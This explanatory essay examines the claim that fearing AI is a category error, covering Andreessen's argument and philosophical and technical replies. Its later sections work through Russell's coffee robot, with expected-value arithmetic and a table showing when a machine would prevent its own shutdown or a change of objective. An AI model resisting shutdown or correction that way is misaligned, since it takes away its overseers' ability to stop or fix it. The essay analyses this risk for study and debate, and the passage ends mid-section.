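# "AI is just math": the argument that fearing or regulating AI is a category error, and the replies

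## Who says that AI is just math, and what do they conclude?

"AI is just math" is a slogan in the public debate over artificial intelligence. Those who use it argue that an AI system is only mathematics and computer code, which cannot want anything, so people who fear that an AI might decide to harm them have mistaken what kind of thing it is. Some add that a law against building certain AI systems would be a law against doing certain calculations. The best-known advocate is Marc Andreessen, an American engineer who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Many AI researchers, including some who invented the technology, disagree. They think future systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend.

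The slogan "AI is just math" tends to conflate three separate questions: whether something made of mathematics can have goals, whether a machine without an evolutionary past would seek power, and what AI laws actually restrict.

### What the machinery does

The slogan describes the machinery accurately. The systems in dispute are neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs by long chains of multiplications and additions. Their basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 2 and their weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = −1.5. Often the neuron then replaces any negative sum with zero, in which case its output here is 0.

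Each neuron in a layer receives the same inputs but has its own weights. If a second neuron has weights 1 and 1, its sum is 3. The two neurons' weights can be written as a grid, called a matrix, with 0.5 and −1 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row. Multiplying this matrix by the pair of inputs gives both sums, −1.5 and 3, in a single operation called matrix multiplication. The layer then replaces the negative sum with 0 and passes 0 and 3 to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Without a step like this cut-off, any stack of layers would be equivalent to one matrix multiplication, and the network could compute only straight-line relationships. This example has four weights, while a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, has billions.

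Those weights start out more or less random, and an automatic process called training adjusts them. Suppose the second neuron, whose output was 3, should have produced 2. The squared error is 1. Calculus gives the rate at which that error grows as each weight grows, which is 2 for the first weight and 4 for the second, because the second weight multiplies the larger input. Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the change is a twentieth of the rate, the weights fall from 1 and 1 to 0.9 and 0.8, and the output falls from 3 to 2.5, which is closer to the target. To train a language model, engineers run this procedure on all the weights at once, over an enormous quantity of text. The error measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment of text. Engineers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

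Engineers write the training procedure and choose the data, and the behaviour comes from the numbers that training produces. This affects how much the slogan can prove. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, conducted by Ben Thompson in the summer of 2023, Andreessen said that anyone can buy a textbook explaining the math and code, that "it's lots of matrix multiplication", and that "you can understand it as a machine". That is true of the arithmetic but much less true of what the arithmetic ends up doing, as some of Andreessen's own allies have said. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of an online conversation in which Andreessen took part that March, a speaker named Amjad enthusiastically explains the success of neural networks by saying "we didn't code the weights and we can't control it".

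Martin Casado, an investor and partner at a16z, came to a similar view. *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写*, a Chinese report by 龙 on one of the firm's 2026 podcasts, says Casado could test a model that had cost $20 billion and still not understand what he was looking at, and that he had given up predicting the limits of such systems. His remark shows that knowing a system's parts is a poor guide to how the whole behaves, but it does not show that AI wants anything, because he was talking about its abilities.

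### The "profound category error"

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) gave the argument its standard form on 6 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Andreessen answers five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, bring crippling inequality, and help people do bad things. He uses "math and code" to answer the fear of extinction. He first traces that fear to old stories about inventions that turn on their makers, such as Prometheus and *Frankenstein*. Then he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error, or category mistake, ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as a colour to a number.

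He argues that AI is math, code and computers, which people build, own, use and control, not a living being primed by billions of years of evolution to fight for survival. He calls the idea that it might develop a mind of its own and motives for killing us "a superstitious handwave". In his view, AI has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. Fortune (2023) repeated the toaster comparison for general readers later that month.

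Set out as steps, the argument runs:

1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers, and it is not alive.
2. Only living things that evolution has shaped have wants or goals.
3. Only something with wants or goals could decide to kill people.
4. So AI could not decide to kill people, and the fear that it will is a confusion, not just an overestimate of the odds.

The fourth step follows from the first three. Andreessen never quite states the second, that only living things can want anything. He goes straight from "not alive" to "doesn't want", but the argument depends almost entirely on that missing step. Hardly anyone disputes that AI runs on mathematics, but that doesn't settle whether a mathematical system can have aims, unless one already believes that only living things can.

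There is a decent case for that belief. Everything people have confidently described as wanting something has been an animal, and evolution explains why animals want things, because creatures indifferent to food and danger left fewer descendants. Computer programs have no comparable history, so anyone who says one has desires seems to need to explain where they came from.

Andreessen's second premise joins two conditions, being alive and having an evolutionary past, but something can meet one without the other. A microbe that chemists assembled from scratch would be alive but have no ancestors, while programmers routinely breed computer code by variation and selection without producing anything alive. Requiring life assumes a view about what wanting is, whereas requiring an evolutionary past assumes a view about where drives come from, which is closer to biology than to philosophy. Andreessen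 uses both conditions, so a reply to one may not answer the other.

The conclusion also applies only to an AI that *decides* to kill. It does not cover people using AI to kill, which Andreessen treats as a separate and real risk, or a system that does great damage because of a design fault.

Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay line by line, accused him of a bait and switch, in which AI has virtues when Andreessen discusses its benefits but is only code when he discusses its dangers. A few pages before the toaster comparison, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", with "the machine version of infinite love". He could answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves and doesn't imply that it feels anything, which seems a fair reading. But a critic can also use "wants" to describe how a system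 behaves, and that makes the charge of category error much weaker.

Andreessen considers the fear of AI confused, so he looks for other reasons it is popular. He suggests that some inventors exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem important, that some experts make a living by raising alarm, and that Californians are prone to joining cults. He also borrows the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from the economics of Prohibition. Baptists sincerely want restrictions, while bootleggers want them in order to shut out competitors, and in his account the bootleggers usually win. He treats developing AI as a moral obligation.

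### Three claims under one slogan

Andreessen soon departed from the strict version. A few weeks after the essay, Thompson asked him in a Stratechery interview why humans should not worry about a smarter newcomer, as chimpanzees might once have worried about humans. Andreessen replied that humans and chimpanzees are both products of a long fight, whereas a machine "has what we design into it" and lacks any inborn drive for conquest. This is a different claim, because it means a machine can have goals if its builders design them in.

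Thompson then raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. Someone who thinks fearing AI is a category error could reply that the machine wants nothing. Andreessen said instead that a machine clever enough to outwit all of humanity would not be stupid enough to care only about paperclips, and that chatbots were already good at moral reasoning. Both of his replies concern which goals an intelligent machine would have, rather than whether it would have any. Thompson noticed that Andreessen was rejecting orthogonality, the idea that a system's intelligence and its aims can vary independently, even though his own picture of a vast intelligence with no drives separates the two just as sharply. Andreessen compared orthogonality to the Marxist theory of false consciousness and did not really address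 Thompson's point.

Andreessen also joked to Thompson that it would alarm him to die in mysterious circumstances, with a money trail showing that an AI had hired the killer. No evidence could support a category error, such as the claim that a number is blue. If evidence could show that an AI had decided to have someone killed, then that idea is a prediction that Andreessen thinks is false, not a category error.

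The claim that AI has only the goals people give it, with no drive to dominate, has better-qualified defenders. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that evolution gave animals a will to power and that nothing gives machines one. People often mistake this for the "just math" argument, but LeCun grants that machines pursue goals and denies only that intelligence brings a hunger for power. His argument is therefore incompatible with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster, and refuting that comparison does not refute it.

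The remaining claim, made by Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and various accelerationist writers, is that restricting AI by law means restricting mathematics. The 2023 essay comes close to saying this when it calls the fear of AI "a conspiracy theory about math and code". This legal claim doesn't depend on whether AI wants anything. Even if it wants nothing, a government might have good reason to control it, as governments control explosives. And if it does have wants, there might still be no way to regulate it without policing what people may calculate.

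### What the accelerationists wrote

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement most often associated with the slogan, favours developing AI as fast as possible and opposes restrictions on it. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, introduced it publicly in a May 2022 post. In the March 2023 conversation, Andreessen described himself as an "un-ironic accelerationist", said that stagnation had been society's main problem since the 1970s, and asked whether that made him e/acc. Jezos replied, "Nailed it", according to diyhpl.us.

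Jezos and bayeslord (2022) do not make the category-error argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the movement's founding texts, and much of what they write there counts against it. They start from thermodynamics. On their account, matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and use it up; life is one result, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence helps living things find resources, and consciousness, they suppose, appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning flesh and blood, and Jezos hopes that consciousness will move into non-biological forms so that it can spread to the stars.

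These claims are hard to reconcile with the comparison of AI to a toaster. If evolution is one case of a process that runs through all matter, then a machine isn't exempt from it because it lacks a biological past. The two writers expect higher intelligences to gain the advantage because they are better at finding and using resources. People who worry about AI say something very similar, less cheerfully. The movement is also an odd ally for the view that machines cannot want things, since it speaks, even if in quotation marks, of following the "will of the universe."

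Jezos and bayeslord's case against regulation also doesn't depend on AI being mathematics. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They argue that regulation reduces variety among technologies and companies, and so slows the whole civilisation's adaptation. Fisher's theorem is about inheritance in breeding populations, and they extend it to markets by analogy, without a derivation. Still, their argument is about the drawbacks of central control, and it would apply equally to drugs or aircraft.

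### Andreessen's position in 2026

Andreessen now makes far larger claims for AI than he did in 2023. *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (Hale, 2026) reports him saying on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had already reached artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks. His firm's notes on that conversation, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), describe AI agents, which take many steps with tools to complete a task, and present AI as an extension of human thinking more than a replacement for it.

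Andreessen's answer to the pessimists has also shifted in emphasis. According to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, since changing eight billion people is messy. In June, Malice and Andreessen (2026), in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity*, discussed common fears of technology, which Andreessen attributed to a misunderstanding of how innovation creates opportunity. These arguments are about speed and economics, and don't depend on whether a machine can have goals. The summaries neither repeat nor withdraw the claim that fearing AI is a category error. On 5 January 2026, the firm's podcast feed again carried a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), which makes the original case that fears of catastrophe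 are misplaced. Andreessen seems to have kept the claim but to rely on it less.

Saying that AI has reached human-level intelligence does not contradict the 2023 essay, whose argument was about what kind of thing AI is and did not depend on AI being weak. Agents are harder to reconcile with the essay. In 2023 Fortune summarised his view of AI as a technical development that responds to prompts. An agent also starts from a prompt, but it may then work for hours, choosing its own intermediate steps. A defender of the essay can reply that the only wants involved are still the user's.

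Andreessen's opinion also carries official weight. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes that he advises the US President as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He has a financial interest in light regulation. His firm backs AI companies and had just raised $15 billion when he recorded Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026), and he has long sat on the board of Meta, as Masnick and Bode mention in their Techdirt posts filed under *marc andreessen*. These interests don't refute his argument. He himself wrote in 2023 that it was not enough to impugn his opponents' motives and that their arguments should be answered on the merits.

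## Can something made of mathematics have goals?

When Andreessen called the fear of AI a "category error", he linked the phrase to Wikipedia's article on category mistakes, so he presumably meant it in the philosophers' sense. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term and made it famous in *The Concept of Mind*. Its first chapter, *Descartes' myth* (1949), describes a foreigner who visits Oxford or Cambridge, sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. He expects another building, but Ryle explains that the university is "just the way in which all that he has already seen ...".

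Ryle was attacking the belief, which he traced to Descartes, that a person is a body plus a separate, non-physical mind. He mocked this as "the Ghost in the Machine". He accepted that people think, and wrote that doing long division and making a joke are both mental processes. He denied only that thinking is an extra thing alongside what people do.

This example can be turned against Andreessen. Someone might look through all the multiplications in a neural network, find no desire among them, and conclude that the network has no goals. If goals are a way the multiplications are organised, that person has made the visitor's mistake. Some of Andreessen's opponents make the same mistake when they imagine an AI "waking up", as if a mind were a separate thing added to the computation.

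### When is a sentence a category mistake?

Ryle proposed a test for category mistakes in 1938, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes. A category mistake is absurd rather than true or false, because some of its words are of the wrong type to go together. "Saturday is in bed" is absurd on any day, whereas "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" makes sense even when it is false. By this test, "AI has goals" is a category mistake only if it would be nonsense no matter what any machine did. Showing that no AI has goals today, or even that none ever will, would not be enough.

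"AI has goals" does not seem to be nonsense of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* points out that denying a category mistake sounds as odd as asserting one: "The number two isn't blue" is hardly better than "The number two is blue". Yet "AI doesn't have goals", which is nearly what Andreessen wrote, sounds like an ordinary claim that someone might dispute. A few paragraphs later, he asks his opponents for a testable hypothesis. Both this request and his joke to Thompson about the money trail treat the idea as a prediction.

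These points about language are not decisive. Philosophers have no agreed definition of a category mistake, and a minority think such sentences are false, in which case Andreessen could be right to deny that AI has goals. The encyclopedia also gives the example "The priest is pregnant", which sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men but normal to people who know that some are women. Similarly, "AI has goals" may sound absurd to people who assume that only animals can have goals. If so, the absurdity comes from the assumption and can't be evidence for it.

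### What "just" leaves out

Most replies to the slogan attack the word "just". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known one at a San Francisco conference in November 2024. "Isn't your brain just math?" he asked, as Hays (2024) reported in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*. He said that a neuron adds up signals and fires, and that by Andreessen's logic nobody should have been afraid of Hitler, because the whole universe is math. Amodei was criticising the slogan as a case against regulation, but his reply also applies to goals. He also said that the AI of the time was not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk.

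Amodei's reply goes too far if taken literally, because a neuron is a cell, and mathematics describes what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more careful in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. They write that humans are "just biochemistry" in the same sense, and that an AI is a physical machine whose operations mathematics can describe. Unlike a number, a computer in a data centre can act on the world, for example by sending an email.

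Yudkowsky and Soares say that concluding an AI is merely mathematical because its parts are mathematical is a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that a whole must have or lack a property because its parts do. Ones and zeros can encode a photograph of flowers, though the digits themselves are nothing like flowers. Brains run on chemicals such as norepinephrine, yet people can think about things other than chemistry.

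Some inferences from parts to whole are valid, though. A chair whose parts are all wooden is itself wooden, but a chair whose parts each weigh less than a kilogram may weigh five. A defender of the slogan therefore needs a reason to think that lacking goals carries over from parts to whole, as being wooden does. The example of the brain doesn't support this, since a person has goals although no single neuron does.

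The philosopher John Searle offered something like a reason in 1980, though he was arguing about understanding rather than goals. He observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why we should expect a simulated mind to be a mind. Perhaps brains produce desire through their chemistry, and a program copies only the pattern. That could well be true of felt desire, but it is much less convincing for anything that consists of doing something, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them, and one that simulates a winning chess move has won.

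The "just biochemistry" reply shows that being mathematical doesn't rule out having goals, but it doesn't show that any AI has them, since mathematics also describes things without goals, such as toasters. Yudkowsky and Soares list what AI systems already do, including writing poetry, driving cars and discovering drugs, and ask where the line is supposed to fall. It's a fair question, but evidence of goals has to come from how a system behaves, not from a list of its abilities.

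### A chess program

Chess programs make a good test, because the arithmetic is simple and hardly anyone thinks they have feelings. A traditional program gives every position a score, for example 1 for each of its pawns, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, minus the same for the opponent's pieces. Suppose it is playing against you and comparing two moves. After the first, one of your replies would leave it at +5 and the other at −3. After the second, your replies would leave it at +2 or +1. The program scores each move by your best reply, the one that leaves it with the lowest score, so the first move gets −3 and the second gets +1, and it plays the second. Real programs look many moves further ahead, and newer ones get their scores from a neural network, but all of this is still arithmetic.

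Suppose you are playing against the chess program, and it is pushing a pawn towards your side of the board, where the pawn would become a queen. If you put a knight in the way, the program recalculates, and the highest-scoring move may now be to chase the knight off with a bishop or to advance a different pawn. Its programmers didn't need to write a rule for this situation. The program also frustrates your plans, because positions in which they succeed get low scores. This behaviour is goal-directed because it reliably steers towards an outcome and changes course when blocked.

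When a chess program attacks a knight, we can explain the move by saying that the program scored it at 1.3 and an alternative at 0.9, or by saying that the program was clearing a path for its pawn. Both explanations can be true, because they describe the same event at different levels. Even a complete arithmetical explanation would not make the one about the pawn false, and the one about the pawn is far more useful to anyone trying to win.

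Daniel Dennett, who had studied under Ryle, built a theory of mind on this observation and often used chess computers to explain it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. You can work from its physics, work from what its designers built it to do, or treat it as a rational agent and expect it to act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett called the third the intentional stance. Opponents can't practically track a chess program's transistors, but they can use this stance to predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail.

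Dennett answered the objection that this would give goals to too many things by requiring that the stance tell you something you didn't already know. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing new, and the same goes for Andreessen's toaster. A river flows around rocks on its way to the sea, but it can't plan. Water that runs into a hollow stays there until the hollow fills, while a chess program will give up its queen to force checkmate five moves later.

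Critics of Dennett, Searle among them, say that such a machine only behaves as if it had goals. They may be right that it feels nothing, but even in people, acting from a motive is not the same as feeling something. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle describes a man who is interested in symbolic logic. He reads about it, works out problems and skips lectures on other subjects, all without any recurring pang of interest. For Ryle, a motive is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass, and people discover one another's motives by seeing how they act on many occasions. His example shows that motives differ from feelings, but it doesn't prove that something with no feelings at all could have motives, since the logician has plenty of other feelings.

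Andreessen's argument depends on treating two senses of "wanting" as one. If "wanting" means felt desire, machines may well lack it, but a system that steered towards an outcome people would hate, and got round their attempts to stop it, would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing. If "wanting" means only steering towards an outcome despite opposition, chess programs already do it, and they are not alive. The argument for AI risk depends only on the steering, though whether a machine feels anything matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it.

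Of course, chess programs are harmless. Every move available to them is on the board, and the off switch isn't.

### Language models as functions

A language model is less obviously goal-directed than a chess program, and the best technical case for the slogan starts from that difference. The security researcher Halvar Flake makes it in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL. Each word or word fragment corresponds to a point in a space with many dimensions, so a text is a path through that space. The model takes the path so far, up to some maximum length, computes a probability for every possible next point, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats the process. Flake calls this "a big recurrence equation" that stops when people stop running it. He finds it as strange to ask whether it will wake up as to ask whether a weather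 simulation will.

Flake had already heard the objection that brains are just proteins and currents, and replies that people are very different from such a function. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped them, and hormones affect their thinking. Nobody can calculate the probability that a given person will say a given sentence, but the calculation is easy for a language model. If the model gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the sequence is their product, 0.01.

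On this view, making a model safe means limiting the total probability of all the sequences that people don't want. Engineers can't yet do that, mainly because nobody can define an undesirable sequence except by giving examples. There are also far too many sequences to check individually, since 50,000 possible fragments can form about 10^47 sequences of only ten fragments. But this definition of the problem is clear, and it doesn't imply that the model feels resentment or ambition.

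Others share the worry about vocabulary. *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025) argues that language models are still too simple for words like "reasoning" and "planning" to be useful. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. It accepts that these terms are often useful but argues that they can narrow research, for example by encouraging researchers to assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language.

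The function view is weak because almost anything a computer does is a function. A chess program maps positions to moves, and someone with the code could calculate its next move exactly, but it would still block your pawn. A system that produces one word at a time can also look ahead. *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* itself quotes Scott Cunningham's account of a study of Anthropic's model Claude. Before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated candidate rhymes such as "rabbit", then built the line to end on one. The post still rejects the word "planning" for this. That seems too strict in ordinary usage, since planning is mostly choosing an end and working out how to reach it.

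Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, makes a different objection in *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*. He agrees that Flake's description fits a model after its initial training on text, when it may answer a question with more questions. But companies then train it into an assistant whose manner stays much the same over thousands of conversations. Calling one OpenAI model more obsequious than another is a quick and accurate way to describe a real difference. Goedecke doubts that these models have an inner life, but his argument doesn't depend on whether they do.

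Flake objects to the language of goals and conspiracies, but not to the idea that these systems could do serious harm. If you connect a random sequence generator to your computer's command line, Flake writes, "literally anything can happen".

Flake avoids that language altogether, while Andreessen is inconsistent about it. Besides the compassionate tutor that Jacobs objected to, Andreessen mentions medical chatbots that he says are already more empathetic than human doctors. Jacobs predicted that Andreessen's essay would never explain how a machine could have every human virtue and no vices, and he cited a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his spouse. But his charge of bait and switch shows only that Andreessen uses two standards. It doesn't apply to Flake, and it isn't evidence that any AI has goals.

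### Playing a part

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and his co-authors Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that a chatbot is playing a character, which lets people describe it in human terms without taking those terms at face value. Its training text contains an enormous number of characters, and its later training and the user's prompt steer it towards playing a helpful assistant. If it says it doesn't want to die, it is producing what such a character might say.

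The three authors add that the model doesn't fully settle on one character. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can answer "yes" and "no" without having chosen anything. When asked at the end to reveal the object, it names one that fits its answers, and it may name a different one if the user regenerates that reply.

This is a good reason to distrust what chatbots say about their own desires, since an alarming confession may come straight from science fiction, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore what they do. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a system only playing a character with an instinct for survival could still do real harm if it can send emails or use other tools. The better argument for calm is that a role can change with the next prompt, so a chatbot's aims may not last long enough to matter. That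 argument becomes weaker if training makes the character more stable, which companies are trying to do.

### Borrowed goals

Another defence is that machines do pursue goals, but the goals really belong to people. A hammer's purpose comes from the carpenter, and when an AI agent books a flight, it is the user who wants to travel. Andreessen suggests something like this when he describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people", and this view is plainly right for most tools.

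However, the people who give a system its goal don't necessarily control it. Programmers gave the chess program the aim of winning, and it beats them. They didn't ask it to trap your bishop on move 20. It arrived at that aim itself, because doing so helped it win. Similarly, a user gives an agent a task and the agent works out the steps, some of which the user might have forbidden.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in his 2023 reply to Andreessen that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. His example shows that people can lose control of a machine they built and own, but not that AI has goals, since a reactor has none.

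The borrowed-goals view also assumes that the machine has the goal its makers intended. For a traditional chess program that is nearly true, because the programmers wrote the scoring rule themselves. Nobody writes a language model's goals that way. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model's outputs score well, and several different aims could produce equally good scores.

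## Would a machine that never evolved seek power or resist being switched off?

Zador and LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that a machine could pursue goals without having any interest in power. They describe intelligence as the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence doesn't supply the goal itself. Animals get their goals from natural selection, which gave even the simplest of them an instinct to survive. Our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to rise in the group, and they think this is why people expect anything intelligent to want to be in charge.

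Other clever animals fit the pattern less well. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI never went through natural selection, so in their view its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. They worry more about AI weapons and lost jobs than about AI seeking power.

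According to the article's subtitle, AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, AI researcher Alex Turner noted that this doesn't follow, because something other than evolution might also produce survival instincts. Turner thinks the article does raise a good question: if people choose an AI's objective, why would that objective reward seeking power?

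The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, gives a more careful version of the evolutionary argument. He and Simon Friedrich think AI systems would become selfish only if people let them evolve through blind natural selection. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, who believes that competition between AI developers already amounts to such selection. Boudry instead compares it to breeding domestic animals, since companies choose to keep the friendly, obedient systems. This is a good reason not to expect an inborn survival instinct, but it doesn't cover a machine that works out that it has to keep running to finish a job.

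### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described such a machine when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot can stop them.

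Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, the chance that someone switches it off first is 0.2, and preventing the shutdown subtracts 0.01. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it fetches the coffee with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If it prevents the shutdown, it gets 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A robot that always picks the option with the higher value will prevent the shutdown. This calculation includes no survival instinct, and staying switched on matters only because the robot can't fetch the coffee otherwise.

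The numbers would be the same if the robot's job were fetching tea or curing a disease. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, are useful for very different goals. The robot does better by preventing shutdown whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value of the task, is greater than the value it loses by preventing it. In Russell's own version the robot loses nothing, so any chance of shutdown is enough to make preventing it worthwhile.

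LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way of adding more later. He also thought people could physically attack even a very intelligent machine, just as a virus can kill a person, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power.

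The objection about finished tasks is correct, but it helps only with tasks that end. A robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee never reaches that point. LeCun's main answer was the safeguards, and he compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. In the example, preventing shutdown is better by 0.19, so a penalty above 0.19 for interfering with the switch reverses the choice. But the penalty has to be large enough for every situation the robot meets, and the robot has to expect that it will apply:

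| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Prevent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Coffee already delivered | 0 | −0.01 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Penalty of 0.25, but the chance of shutdown is 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Penalty of 0.25, which the robot expects to escape half the time | 0.8 | 0.865 |

Designers could make the penalty enormous, but they would still have to define what counts as interfering. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he said that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around the switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Zador had first argued that killing people would be a poor strategy for the robot, because they might retaliate. If a fight carried a 0.3 chance of destroying the robot, for instance, fighting would be worth at most 0.7, less than leaving the switch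 alone.

Russell also doubted that only stupid people give machines bad objectives. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company no longer chose posts to maximise clicks. Russell replied that it must have stopped because a platform reaching billions of people had been using the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, since companies and governments constantly correct bad incentives. He agreed that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed objective, and concluded that people must be able to update it. But the coffee calculation applies to updates as well, because a robot that expects someone to change its objective from coffee to tea can also expect to deliver less coffee, which gives it a reason to prevent the change.

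Russell's solution is to make the machine unsure what people want. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that fetching the coffee would cause harm worth −2, and that the person will switch it off only in that case. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.8, because the shutdown prevents the harm. Preventing shutdown is now worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) − 0.01 = 0.39. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, at least while it believes the person is a good judge.

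Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, moderated the debate. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can give machines the right objectives, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success while Russell was not. Turner thought both sides had missed the real issue, which was how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, or to result from training.

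### LeCun's alternative to language models

LeCun has since promoted designs that he says will have built-in guardrails (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*). In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he called for machines that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that such a machine would predict the results of possible actions and search for a sequence that leads to the outcome people specify. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted safety "by design" with fine-tuning, the further training that language models depend on.

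LeCun is therefore hard to cite in support of the view that today's chatbots are harmless by nature. According to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he considers language models intrinsically unsafe. He also thinks they are a dead end, and in December 2025, on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, he called the plan to reach superintelligence by training ever larger ones "complete bullshit". His company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

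He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field, but told Manyika that "we will still be their boss". French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that, at the 2026 VivaTech conference, he compared people who want to block AI because it is dangerous to the authorities who resisted the printing press.

An objective-driven machine would be more like Russell's coffee robot than a language model is, because it would choose actions by how well they served an explicit objective. The guardrails would act as the penalties in the table. Engineers could read and edit a written guardrail, which is an advantage over searching billions of weights for one. But LeCun said in 2019 that part of the objective would have to be trainable. Someone would then have to check that the machine had learned the right thing.

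It isn't clear that language models do the coffee calculation. LeCun pointed out in 2019 that engineers trained AI systems in advance, and the systems then did their tasks without consulting the objective. He also said that essentially none of them were autonomous, which is no longer true now that agents work through long tasks on their own. But his point about training still matters. Turner now warns against assuming that an AI will pursue whatever its training rewarded, because rewards change how a network behaves and needn't become its goal. The calculation shows what a perfect maximiser would do, but we need experiments to find out whether trained models behave anything like one.

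### Testing language models for goals

Andreessen asked his opponents in 2023, "What is the testable hypothesis?" One is that language models steer towards goals. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They defined goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities to achieve the goal in its instructions, as distinct from how capable it is.

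The tasks involved stacking toy blocks in a text-based simulation. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using imprecise measurements that it could repeat without limit. The researchers separately tested how well the model estimated heights, then calculated how tall a tower it would build if it made full use of that skill. For example, if random choices give a tower of 14 cm, full use of the skill would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm, its score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75, where 1 means full use of the skill and 0 means no better than chance.

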